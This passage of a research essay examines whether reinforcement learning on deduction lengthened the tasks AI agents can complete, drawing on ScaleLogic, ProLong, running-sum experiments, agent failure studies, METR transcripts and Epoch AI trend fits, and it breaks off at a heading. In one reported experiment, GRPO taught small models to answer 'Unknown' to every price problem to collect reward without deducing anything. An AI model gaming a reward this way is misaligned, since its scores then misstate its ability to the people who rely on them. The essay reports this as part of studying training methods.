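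The GRPO model could write out steps and was also trained differently, so the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. It does show that a model can learn to use written steps from rewards for its final answers.

### Training on proofs of a chosen depth

Wang and colleagues used ScaleLogic, a collection of artificial logic problems, to find that the training a model needs grows as a power of proof depth. Each problem lists facts and rules in plain English, followed by four statements, exactly one of which can be proved. A program builds a proof of each statement backwards, as ProLong's does, until it reaches the chosen depth. It then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering a single fact or rule in each. It also adds a few irrelevant rules, shuffles the lines and uses made-up words for the properties. The break can be anywhere in a proof, so the model has to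 search for a proof of each statement.

ScaleLogic also controls which kinds of rule a problem may contain. There are five levels, and each adds something to the one before.

| Rules allowed | Example of what is new | γ | Training steps when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If … then" | If Ann is a baker, she gets up early | 1.05 | × 2.1 |
| Adding "and" | If Ann gets up early and has a car, she drives to work | 1.67 | × 3.2 |
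| Adding "not" | If Ann drives to work, she is not on the bus | 1.77 | × 3.4 |
| Adding "or" | If Ann has the day off, she is at home or at the lake | 2.11 | × 4.3 |
| Adding "for all" | Anyone who is a baker gets up early | 2.60 | × 6.1 |

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its built-in thinking mode switched off. For each maximum depth D, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy on problems of every depth from 1 to D. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO, and an answer earned a reward only if it was correct and in the required format. They then counted T, the number of training steps before the model solved 90% of 1,000 new problems on its first attempt. The result was

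$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

where the exponent γ depends on the rules allowed. Doubling the depth multiplies the training steps by 2^γ. That is 2^1.05, or about 2.1, for the simplest logic and 2^2.60, or about 6.1, for the richest. In the richest logic, for example, the model needed 98 steps for a maximum depth of 8 and 414 for a maximum depth of 14. From the first of these figures, the formula predicts 98 × (14/8)^2.60, or about 420.

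In all five logics, a power law fitted the relationship between proof depth and the training required better than an exponential did. Under an exponential, each extra level of depth would multiply the training required by the same factor, and training on deep proofs would soon become impractical. The experiments reached a depth of only 14 in the richest logic, compared with 96 in the simplest, so extrapolating the power law very far would be risky.

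Counting steps also understates how much computation depth requires, because deeper problems have longer texts and need longer answers. When Wang and colleagues measured arithmetic operations instead, γ ranged from 1.44 to 3.12, so doubling the depth takes between 2.7 and 8.7 times as many operations. The 90% threshold is fairly lenient too, because it applies to a mixture of depths and a model can reach it while doing worse on the deepest problems.

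Richer logic seems to take more training because the model has to establish several premises or keep several possibilities open. Problem length alone doesn't explain the difference. Problems with the simplest logic and a maximum depth of 96 averaged about 3,000 tokens and took 80 training steps, while those with the richest logic and a maximum depth of 8 averaged 744 tokens and took 98. The extra vocabulary doesn't explain it either, since padding simple rules with empty phrases such as "and True" made little difference to the training needed.

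The order of the training problems also mattered. In the logic with "and", γ was 1.33 when the depth rose gradually during training, 1.70 when all depths were mixed from the start, and 2.36 when every problem had the maximum depth. Models trained only on deep problems kept giving short answers for a long time before their chains of thought lengthened and their accuracy rose. Starting with shallow problems made the chains lengthen sooner.

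Training on deeper proofs also helped with proofs deeper than any in the training set. A model trained to depth 14 in the richest logic still scored 40% at depth 28, where chance is 25%. Accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth. The models had learned something that carried over to greater depths, but not a procedure they could repeat indefinitely.

### Whether the reward was responsible

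In further experiments, Wang and colleagues varied only the type of training, keeping the model and the training problems the same. They used the richest logic with a maximum depth of 8. The right-hand column gives the average score on eight other benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 49.4% |
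| Rewards for correct answers | 90% | 55.7% |
| Rewards for the right format only | 37% | 49.4% |
| Random rewards | 32% | 48.1% |
| Imitation of correct proofs | 97% | 24.1% |

Pretraining cannot explain these differences because every row starts from the same model. Practice on logic problems alone cannot explain them either, since rewards that ignored correctness brought almost no improvement. The average response of the model rewarded for correct answers grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens, while the responses of the other two models trained with rewards became shorter. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning deepens deduction partly by teaching a model to write more steps.

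But the model that imitated correct proofs did even better on ScaleLogic, so reinforcement learning is not the only way to increase depth. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's other abilities, while imitation halved the average score on the other benchmarks. That drop may be due more to the uniform, program-written proofs than to imitation in general, because learning from a stronger model's chains of thought has worked well elsewhere.

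Wang and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for its final answers mostly reasoned soundly when it answered correctly. Such a model could instead have learned to guess well and write nonsense before the answer. The researchers ran a theorem prover on the statements in 1,768 correct responses, and about 95% of the statements followed from the given facts and rules. In 89% of the responses, the final answer also followed from what the model had already stated. The other 11% include some valid arguments that skipped steps.

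The gains on other benchmarks were largest after training in the richest logic to depth 14. The average score rose from 49.39% to 60.05%, and the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam doubled from 22% to 44%. Training in the simplest logic never raised the average above about 52%, even at depth 96, so the gains evidently don't depend on depth alone. The model seems to benefit from having to consider cases and combine conditions, as many mathematics problems also require.

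An 8-billion-parameter model gained almost as much, 9.6 points, and showed similar exponents. Nobody has shown that this pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger. The eight benchmarks also contain only questions that a model can answer in a single response, so these gains support the narrow version's claim about depth but leave its claim about agents untested.

### When correct answers are too rare

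In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) started reinforcement learning on much harder problems, training three small models on two kinds of deep problem with no shallow ones first. In one kind, the model is given relations among the prices of 15 dishes and has to work out the price of one dish, which takes 5 to 14 steps. Half of these problems lack a necessary relation, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the other kind, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a chain of 15 logical inferences, so guessing scores 50%.

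| Training | Prices: 0.6B model | Prices: 1.7B | Prices: 3B | Logic: 0.6B | Logic: 1.7B | Logic: 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50% | 50% | 50% | 61% | 78% | 50% |
| GRPO on easier problems first | 50% | 97% | 94% | 87% | 91% | 89% |
| GRPO with a correct solution in each group | 61% | 99% | 66% | 83% | 86% | 78% |

On the price problems, GRPO by itself taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which scored exactly 50%. Before training, the models almost never worked out a price correctly, so most groups of answers to solvable problems were entirely wrong and gave GRPO nothing to reinforce. "Unknown" was the correct answer to the unsolvable problems, so GRPO reinforced that response instead.

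Standard GRPO can teach deep deduction. On the logic problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 78% without help, and the smallest model also improved. On the price problems, GRPO lacked early successes to learn from. Liu and colleagues provided these either by training first on easier problems or by adding a correct solution to each group of answers. ScaleLogic's mixture of depths probably provides them too, since even a weak model can solve some of the shallow problems.

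The easier problems used in the first stage of training have to suit the model. When these were price problems with eight dishes instead of five, the 3-billion-parameter model learned nothing from them and then failed on the harder problems too. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, which comes from a newer family, learned faster with eight dishes than with five.

Other researchers have applied a similar idea to mathematics. According to Wang and colleagues, R-Horizon (Lu and colleagues, 2025) and h1 (Motwani and colleagues, 2025) both link problems that a model can solve individually into chains of dependent steps, and study whether reinforcement learning can reduce failures on long chains. Linking existing problems produces deep problems with answers that a program can check, without anyone having to write new ones. Composition-RL uses a similar method, and its training on linked pairs of problems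 improved performance on chains of three.

### Ordinary and reasoning models compared

Tests of finished models give less consistent results. He et al. used seven standard rules of inference to build LogicTree, a set of 9,600 deduction problems at eight levels of depth. They tested ordinary and reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 on it.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 8 | Average of all eight depths |
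|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 63% | 28% | 13% | 0% | 22% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 66% | 7% | 3% | 0% | 18% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 74% | 25% | 10% | 2% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 96% | 66% | 46% | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training on LogicTree | 36% | 15% | 8% | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on LogicTree | 90% | 76% | 67% | 31% | 60% |

OpenAI's two reasoning models did only about as well as GPT-4o, although DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44% and DeepSeek-V3 only 9%. One reason the OpenAI models did not score higher is that LogicTree lets a model answer "Unknown" but always counts this as wrong. He et al. found that o4-mini answered "Unknown" very often, and that when it gave a definite answer, it was right much more often than the other models. Its low score is therefore due to caution as well as limited depth. The deepest problems are also harder for reasons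 other than depth, because they have more branches and require seven intermediate conclusions.

The 7-billion-parameter model improved far more than these comparisons between finished models suggest, and solved 31% of problems at depth 8. But it was trained on LogicTree problems, and its reward depended both on outcomes and on whether its chains of thought made the correct answer more probable. The result shows that some form of reinforcement learning can greatly increase depth on a familiar type of problem.

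ScaleLogic separates reasoning models from non-reasoning models more clearly. Wang and colleagues gave six larger models 30 problems at each even depth from 4 to 32, in the richest logic. Of the two models that answered without extended thinking, GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The four reasoning models lasted longer, although their accuracy dropped noticeably beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5-397B matched the specially trained 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy of 40% at depth 28.

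These comparisons are suggestive, but the models differ in size, pretraining and age as well as in whether they learned to reason. We would expect the reasoning models to do better if the narrow version were true, but also if newer models simply had better pretraining.

An older benchmark, ZebraLogic (Lin and colleagues, 2025), measures the difficulty of grid puzzles by the number of possible arrangements. In such a puzzle, a solver might use a list of clues to work out who lives in each house and what pet each person keeps. Al-Negheimish and colleagues summarize ZebraLogic's main result as a sharp fall in accuracy once a puzzle has more than ten million possible arrangements. A puzzle with many arrangements does not necessarily require deep deduction, because a single clue can sometimes rule out most of them. Still, reinforcement learning on ScaleLogic improved Qwen3-4B's score on 500 of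 these puzzles from 65% to 75%, so the training helped with a kind of deduction it did not include.

### Where reasoning models still fail

Much stronger models also reach a limit. On the Prolog benchmark ProLong, most of the eight models tested were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5, the best of them, until depth 12 but scored near 50% by depth 22. All eight are reasoning models. Without ordinary models for comparison, the results show a limit on trained reasoning but not how much of the depth the models reached came from the training.

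The problems are not intrinsically difficult. Only one rule could establish each conclusion, so a solver never has to choose between rules, and a standard Prolog program solves even the largest problems in about half a second. The difficulty for the models is carrying out many simple steps without losing track.

As the proofs got deeper, several models answered more often that the conclusion could not be proved. That answer is correct half of the time, so accuracy levels off near 50%. Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning at depth 22 and found that it had wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable conclusions, usually because it claimed that a fact was missing when it was there. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable conclusions, but identified the missing fact in only 11% of those cases. GPT-5.5 identified the missing fact in 34 of its 84 correct rejections.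 Some of the correct answers on deep problems therefore involved no successful deduction, and accuracy overstates how well the models reason at that depth.

Long texts are part of the reason models fail at greater depths. In the main set of problems, depth and length rise together so closely that a statistical model attributed nearly all of the effect to length and found no significant effect of depth. Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not trust this result, because when two causes are so closely linked, small random errors can easily shift the estimated effect from one to the other. In their second set of problems, which keeps the text the same at every depth, depth and length each had a significant effect, of similar size. But that test stopped at depth 10, so the causes of failure at greater depths are less certain.

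The models' output limits may also have been too low. Five of the eight could produce at most 64,000 tokens, and the three Qwen models at most 82,000. The median problem at depth 22 is about 62,000 tokens long, and nearly every line matters to the proof, so a model that wrote out the whole proof could easily exceed the limit. The Qwen3.5 models often did run out of tokens, even at depth 10. For most of the other models, the chains of thought stopped getting longer as the proofs got deeper, and the models answered without following the proof to the end. A higher limit might not help these models much unless they also learned to keep reasoning, as Qwen3-4B did when ScaleLogic rewarded it for correct answers.

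## How better reasoning could lengthen the tasks an agent completes

A model answers a logic problem in a single response, whereas an agent works in turns. In each turn, the model reads the record of the task so far, reasons, and chooses an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the output to the record. A long task can take dozens of turns, so deeper deduction lengthens time horizons only if it helps across turns as well as within one.

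Suppose an agent has to find out why a billing program charges some customers twice. It reads the code and sees that the program retries a payment when the bank is slow to reply. A payment can succeed even when the reply is slow, so some retries charge the customer a second time. A model that chains steps more reliably should get this short deduction right more often. Better reasoning could also improve the agent's plan, for instance if it checks which other programs use the retry code before changing it. And it could keep a wrong conclusion in one turn from spoiling later turns, if the model rethinks the problem instead of building on what it wrote before.

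Other parts of the job depend less on deduction. The agent has to spot the one relevant line in a long log, keep going when its first fix fails, and undo that fix before trying another. Tests of proof depth such as ProLong leave all of this out, because the text gives every fact and nothing the model writes changes the problem.

### From step accuracy to task length

If a model gets every step right with the same probability p and any error is fatal, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the 50% length, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

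$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy, that length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.5% to about 138. Going from 99% to 99.5% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. Time horizons can therefore keep doubling even as the gains in step accuracy shrink. This explains how reasoning training could have a large effect on horizons, but it isn't evidence that it did, because anything else that raised step accuracy would have the same effect.

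In practice, agents' error rates vary, and an error doesn't always make the task fail. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Correcting errors matters as much as avoiding them. If corrections took no extra work, an agent that gets 99% of steps right and corrects half of its errors could complete tasks as long as one that gets 99.5% right and corrects none.

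Errors also come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the mistakes. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5% and 58%. At a constant 3% error rate, half of all runs would contain a mistake by step 23, and the software runs averaged 28 steps. After making a mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks.

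METR's data also count against a constant failure rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher, had proposed that agents fail at a fixed rate per minute of human task time. He withdrew the idea after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a curve that lets the rate change. For every model, the estimated rate fell as tasks got longer, and Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts the curve's typical shape parameter at about 0.6. With that value, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% at a constant rate. Newer models mainly had a lower overall failure rate, which declined about as fast as in older models.

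This doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR's results don't record when a run went wrong, and a mixture of tasks that an agent finds easy and tasks it can't do at all would produce a similar curve. Hamilton found that the new curve fits about as well as METR's logistic one.

### The running-sum experiment

To see what happens to accuracy during a long task, Sinha and colleagues designed one in which every step is equally hard. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. If they named "river" (40) in the first turn and "chair" (−15) in the second, the correct totals would be 40 and then 25. The model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to plan, so any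 error is a failure to carry out known steps.

The first test used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They received one word per turn and answered without thinking first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. The models could look up numbers and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did these tasks separately, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

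Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required the same knowledge of every model. The benefit did not level off across the sizes tested. This supports pretraining as a rival explanation for longer horizons, because larger models were more reliable over many turns even when they did no thinking.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Either the growing length of the conversation or the models' earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's past answers with invented ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

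Both causes mattered. With a history of correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, though the drop was smaller for larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes each model made, and increasing model size did not fix this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from pretraining, because another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a long series of wrong answers.

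Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer was wrong. This is the most direct evidence that a trained chain of thought can stop errors from spreading between turns.

Reinforcement learning's share of the credit is less clear. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also point out that the software deletes a thinking model's earlier chains of thought, so the model starts each turn afresh. The chains of thought they inspected never referred back to previous answers. Ordinary models also improved when they could see only the last few turns, which supports the explanation that deleting earlier text helps. The Qwen3 models still self-conditioned with thinking switched off, so the training alone did not protect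 them.

Simply asking a model to reason didn't solve the problem. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when they wrote out their steps, and instructions to recheck the previous total gave mixed results. But Gemma3's earlier reasoning had to stay in the conversation, because without it the models stopped reasoning after a few turns. The Qwen3 models kept reasoning even after the software deleted their earlier thoughts. Sinha and colleagues attribute this habit to reinforcement learning, and it may be an important part of what the training contributes.

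Thinking also let models complete more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

| Reasoning model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Large models that answered directly couldn't manage more than six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1 passed 100. In a test on Gemma3, a majority vote among many short answers helped only slightly, even with as many tokens as a chain of thought would use, presumably because separate answers can't build on one another. All four models in the table are reasoning models, so whether a model had this kind of training can't by itself explain the eighteenfold gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

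### How far the running sum resembles an agent's work

Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks. High single-turn scores may not be necessary, since an agent with access to Python would add 2,000 numbers with a line of code. The ability to keep track of a changing situation matters more, because an agent can't leave all of that to a program.

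Something like self-conditioning seems to occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They found this pattern in an estimated 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a simulated household, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of research questions. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat itself because it has no better idea, in which case removing the earlier mistakes from its record wouldn't help.

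The greatest difference is that an agent's mistakes change its environment. In the running-sum task, all the words stay in the conversation, so a model can ignore its wrong totals and add everything up again. An agent that has deleted a file can't get it back by reasoning again. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences with agents that filled in grids such as a weekly meal plan. At 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value, the researchers saved the state of the task, edited the agent's history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

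In one version, the record falsely showed that the agent had entered the right value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The models then got 44% of the next few unfinished entries right, down from 50%. In another version, the researchers left the mistake in the record and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value. The models then got 66% right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. So hiding past errors, which helped in the running-sum task, can hurt an agent that still has to repair them. A model that reasons afresh each turn will benefit only if it also checks what its earlier actions did.

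### Plans, evidence and feedback

Better reasoning could prevent many mistakes in real agent runs. Rahman and colleagues found that the first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the most common mistakes overall, but about two-thirds of them followed from an earlier error. An agent that seems bad at using tools may therefore have started from a false belief. AI judges assigned these categories, and they agreed fairly well on broad types of error but poorly on finer ones.

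Some evidence suggests that reasoning one step at a time isn't enough for good planning. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions by following links through a network of facts. When the model chose the most promising link at each step, it often started with one that led nowhere, and it rarely recovered. It did much better when it simulated what would follow each link before choosing one. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first choice, so most of the difference came from early mistakes.

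Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that better step-by-step reasoning, including reasoning learned by reinforcement learning, can't by itself produce coherent plans. Their experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim because its main model, Llama 3.1 8B, is not a reasoning model. In a long chain of thought, a model can try several plans and compare where they lead. Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do this probably depends on whether the training problems include first moves that look good but fail later.

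Agents also overlook evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Catching such mistakes may take little deduction. In one example, an agent that had to message a colleague called Alex Turner changed its own account's name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Checking the recipient's name would have revealed the error.

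Thinking may make such evidence easier to notice. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the steps in an agent's run, reports that Gemini's accuracy on the longest runs held up with thinking on but dropped substantially with it off. This is a single comparison, though, and judging another agent's work may be easier for a model than noticing its own mistakes. According to *ReflectPO* (2026), agents on a separate benchmark were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognizing errors from outside.

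Feedback from the environment may matter more than how well the agent reflects. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents' own reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages often exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but couldn't fix it, because their environment gave them less information. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. A reasoning model can make good use of error messages, but deeper deduction won't supply them when the environment doesn't.

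### What METR found in the transcripts

To find out why horizons had lengthened, Kwa and colleagues at METR picked five groups of tasks on which newer models had improved a great deal, including cybersecurity puzzles and training machine-learning models. Contractors read every run on these tasks and noticed that the newer models used tools better, repeated failed actions less often, and were better at logic and programming.

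In one task, for example, an agent had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. GPT-4o looked only at buildings completed that year, while o1-preview included older ones. This is a gain in reasoning, but hardly in deduction depth. o1-preview also had more mundane advantages, such as editing files efficiently, whereas GPT-4o sometimes wrote a program by issuing a separate command for each line.

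Kwa and colleagues also sampled 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The clearest change is that o1 rarely kept repeating an action that didn't work. One would expect this if reasoning training stopped errors from carrying over into later turns. Errors of reasoning and planning rose from 10 of 31 failures to 13 of 32, but o1 may not have made them more often, because the table covers only failed runs. o1 failed less often, and its failures were on harder tasks.

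Reasoning training may not explain all of the drop in repetition, because the scaffolds also differed. GPT-4's scaffold ran the single command that the model proposed. The scaffold for o1 had the model write a plan and then propose six commands, three of which ignored the plan to add variety. The model scored all six, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest score. This process can help an agent escape a loop however its model was trained. Kwa and colleagues also saw better recovery from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, before reasoning models appeared.

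METR's tasks also suit agents that recover well from mistakes. Very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, except for submitting an answer too early, and agents did worse where feedback was unclear. Better recovery could therefore lengthen measured horizons more than it would help in work where a single mistake has serious consequences.

Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, so it may have lacked persistence more than logic. This pattern may have been specific to o1 or a result of the harder tasks. But practice on agent tasks does seem to improve persistence. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on runs of different lengths. On 36 tasks, successes in which an agent hit an error and repaired it rose from 27 after training on the shortest runs to 42 after training on the longest.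 Successes in which the agent avoided the problem altogether rose from 42 to 54, so the longer runs taught more than persistence.

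## When and where progress sped up

If training models to reason sped up progress, trend lines of AI ability should steepen soon after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. They do steepen in 2024, but models without this training were already improving quickly that summer, which makes it harder to attribute the change to the training.

### Two dates for the speed-up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. A 40% speed-up would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

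OpenAI released o1-preview in September, five months after the first date and about a month before the second. A speed-up that really began in April would count against the claim, since reasoning models can't have caused something that came before them. But break dates are imprecise, and a jump in September could show up as a bend in April. If new models suddenly score far above old ones, and the fitted line can bend but not jump, the line may have to steepen before the new models arrive.

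The scores of ordinary models, those without reasoning training, are a better check. According to Epoch AI, the top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for ordinary models. The 6 is an average over two years in which ordinary models improved at very different rates.

| Ordinary model with the top score | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
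| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

Ordinary models gained almost nothing in the year after GPT-4 and then 11 points in the next year, not far below the reasoning models' 14. They gained 3.5 of those points by June 2024, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. So the index probably sped up in the spring of 2024, and something other than reasoning models started the speedup. The flat year before that may be partly measurement error, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

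Reasoning models then brought a jump in scores. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while the best ordinary model that month, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. At 11 points a year, ordinary models would have needed about eight months to close that gap.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for a speed-up more formally by comparing eight curves on four measures. The first two were the index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third combined results from several mathematics tests, including mock AIME exams. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without using outside tools.

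Not every model had taken every mathematics test, so Epoch AI used a formula that puts models and questions on the same scale:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here θᵢ is the ability of model i, b_j is the difficulty of question j, and a_j sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model that took only hard tests can then be placed on the same scale as one that took only easy tests, as long as other models took some of both.

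The simplest of the eight curves was a straight line, meaning constant progress. For time horizons, which are on a logarithmic scale, this is a constant doubling time. Another curve was a line that could bend once. Five more steepened continuously, and the most extreme reached infinity on a definite date. The last was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for ordinary models.

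Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released before a cut-off date and used it to predict the scores of models released in the next six months, then repeated the test with later cut-offs. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly. Epoch AI also tried four ways of preparing the data, such as including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether leaving out a few data points changed the ranking of the curves.

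On the index, time horizons and mathematics, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This is consistent with the claim that reasoning training increased both deduction depth and time horizons, to the extent that mathematics is a proxy for deduction.

However, the two lines barely overlap in time. Epoch AI's record of leading non-reasoning models ends in February 2025, five months after the first reasoning models appeared, so dividing models by type is nearly the same as dividing them by date. Any other lasting change in late 2024 would also make the two lines fit well. Test-time compute, reinforcement learning and written reasoning all grew within the same few months, as Epoch AI warns, and the trend lines can't separate their effects.

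Several of the continuously steepening curves also predicted well on each measure, so progress may have accelerated gradually, with no particular starting point. Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The index and the mathematics measure probably share some benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line fitted its data best, showing no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed recent reinforcement learning at tasks like these, which allow few attempts and no tools. If that is right, the result is a problem for the narrow version of the claim, because writing a program without tools is close to the self-contained problems that reasoning models practise on, so one would expect the benefit to carry over. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning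 models, and Epoch AI warns that a real change of pace could be hard to detect with so little.

### Ordinary models were already on the faster trend

The timing problem is easiest to see in METR's original time horizons for five models released in 2024. The index scores are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Release | Type | Time horizon | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May | Ordinary | 9.2 minutes | 128.8 |
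| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June | Ordinary | 18.2 minutes | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | September | Reasoning | 22.1 minutes | 135.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October | Ordinary | 29.0 minutes | 134.3 |
| o1 | December | Reasoning | 39.2 minutes | 142.7 |

Each newer model has a longer horizon, whether or not it is a reasoning model. Among ordinary models, the horizon tripled in a little over five months from GPT-4o to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling about every 98 days. The pace from GPT-4o to o1 was nearly the same, with a doubling roughly every 100 days. Horizons were therefore already growing quickly among ordinary models, and the first two reasoning models did not clearly raise the rate.

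The horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, and the intervals for other models typically run from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. An interval that wide around o1-preview's 22.1 minutes would include the estimates for both Claude models. The order of the models is probably more reliable than the width of the intervals implies, because the intervals mostly reflect which tasks METR chose, and an easier set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon. But o1-preview and o1 used a slightly different scaffold from the others, so small differences between them and the Claude models mean little.

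On the index, o1 scores 8.4 points above the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap well outside the margin of error. Its time horizon is 35% longer, which is about as much growth as would be expected in the roughly seven weeks between the two releases, at the pace METR measured for models since 2024. Reasoning training seems to have brought a large, immediate gain on benchmark questions but hardly any immediate gain for agents beyond the existing trend.

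That is hard to reconcile with the narrow version, in which practice on self-contained problems is enough to lengthen horizons. It is plausible that o1's poor use of tools hid an ability that later models could use, but that would make training with tools part of the explanation. The broad version is easier to defend, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had reinforcement learning, possibly on agent tasks.

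The measured rate of progress also depends on where the trend starts. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, so horizons had grown slowly for more than a year before GPT-4o. From GPT-4 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ordinary models doubled their horizon about every eight months, close to the seven-month doubling time METR found for the period since 2019. On this reading, the burst of progress in mid-2024 was ordinary models returning to the long-run trend after a slow year.

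Catching up can't explain the growth that followed. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every 113 days. Measured from o3 in April, the doubling time is about 158 days, which is still faster than the old trend. The leading models by then were reasoning models, so there is better evidence that reasoning training sustained the fast growth than that it started it. We lack a non-reasoning model developed with as much effort over the same months, which would show how far horizons would have grown without this training.

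### How much the trend depends on the tasks

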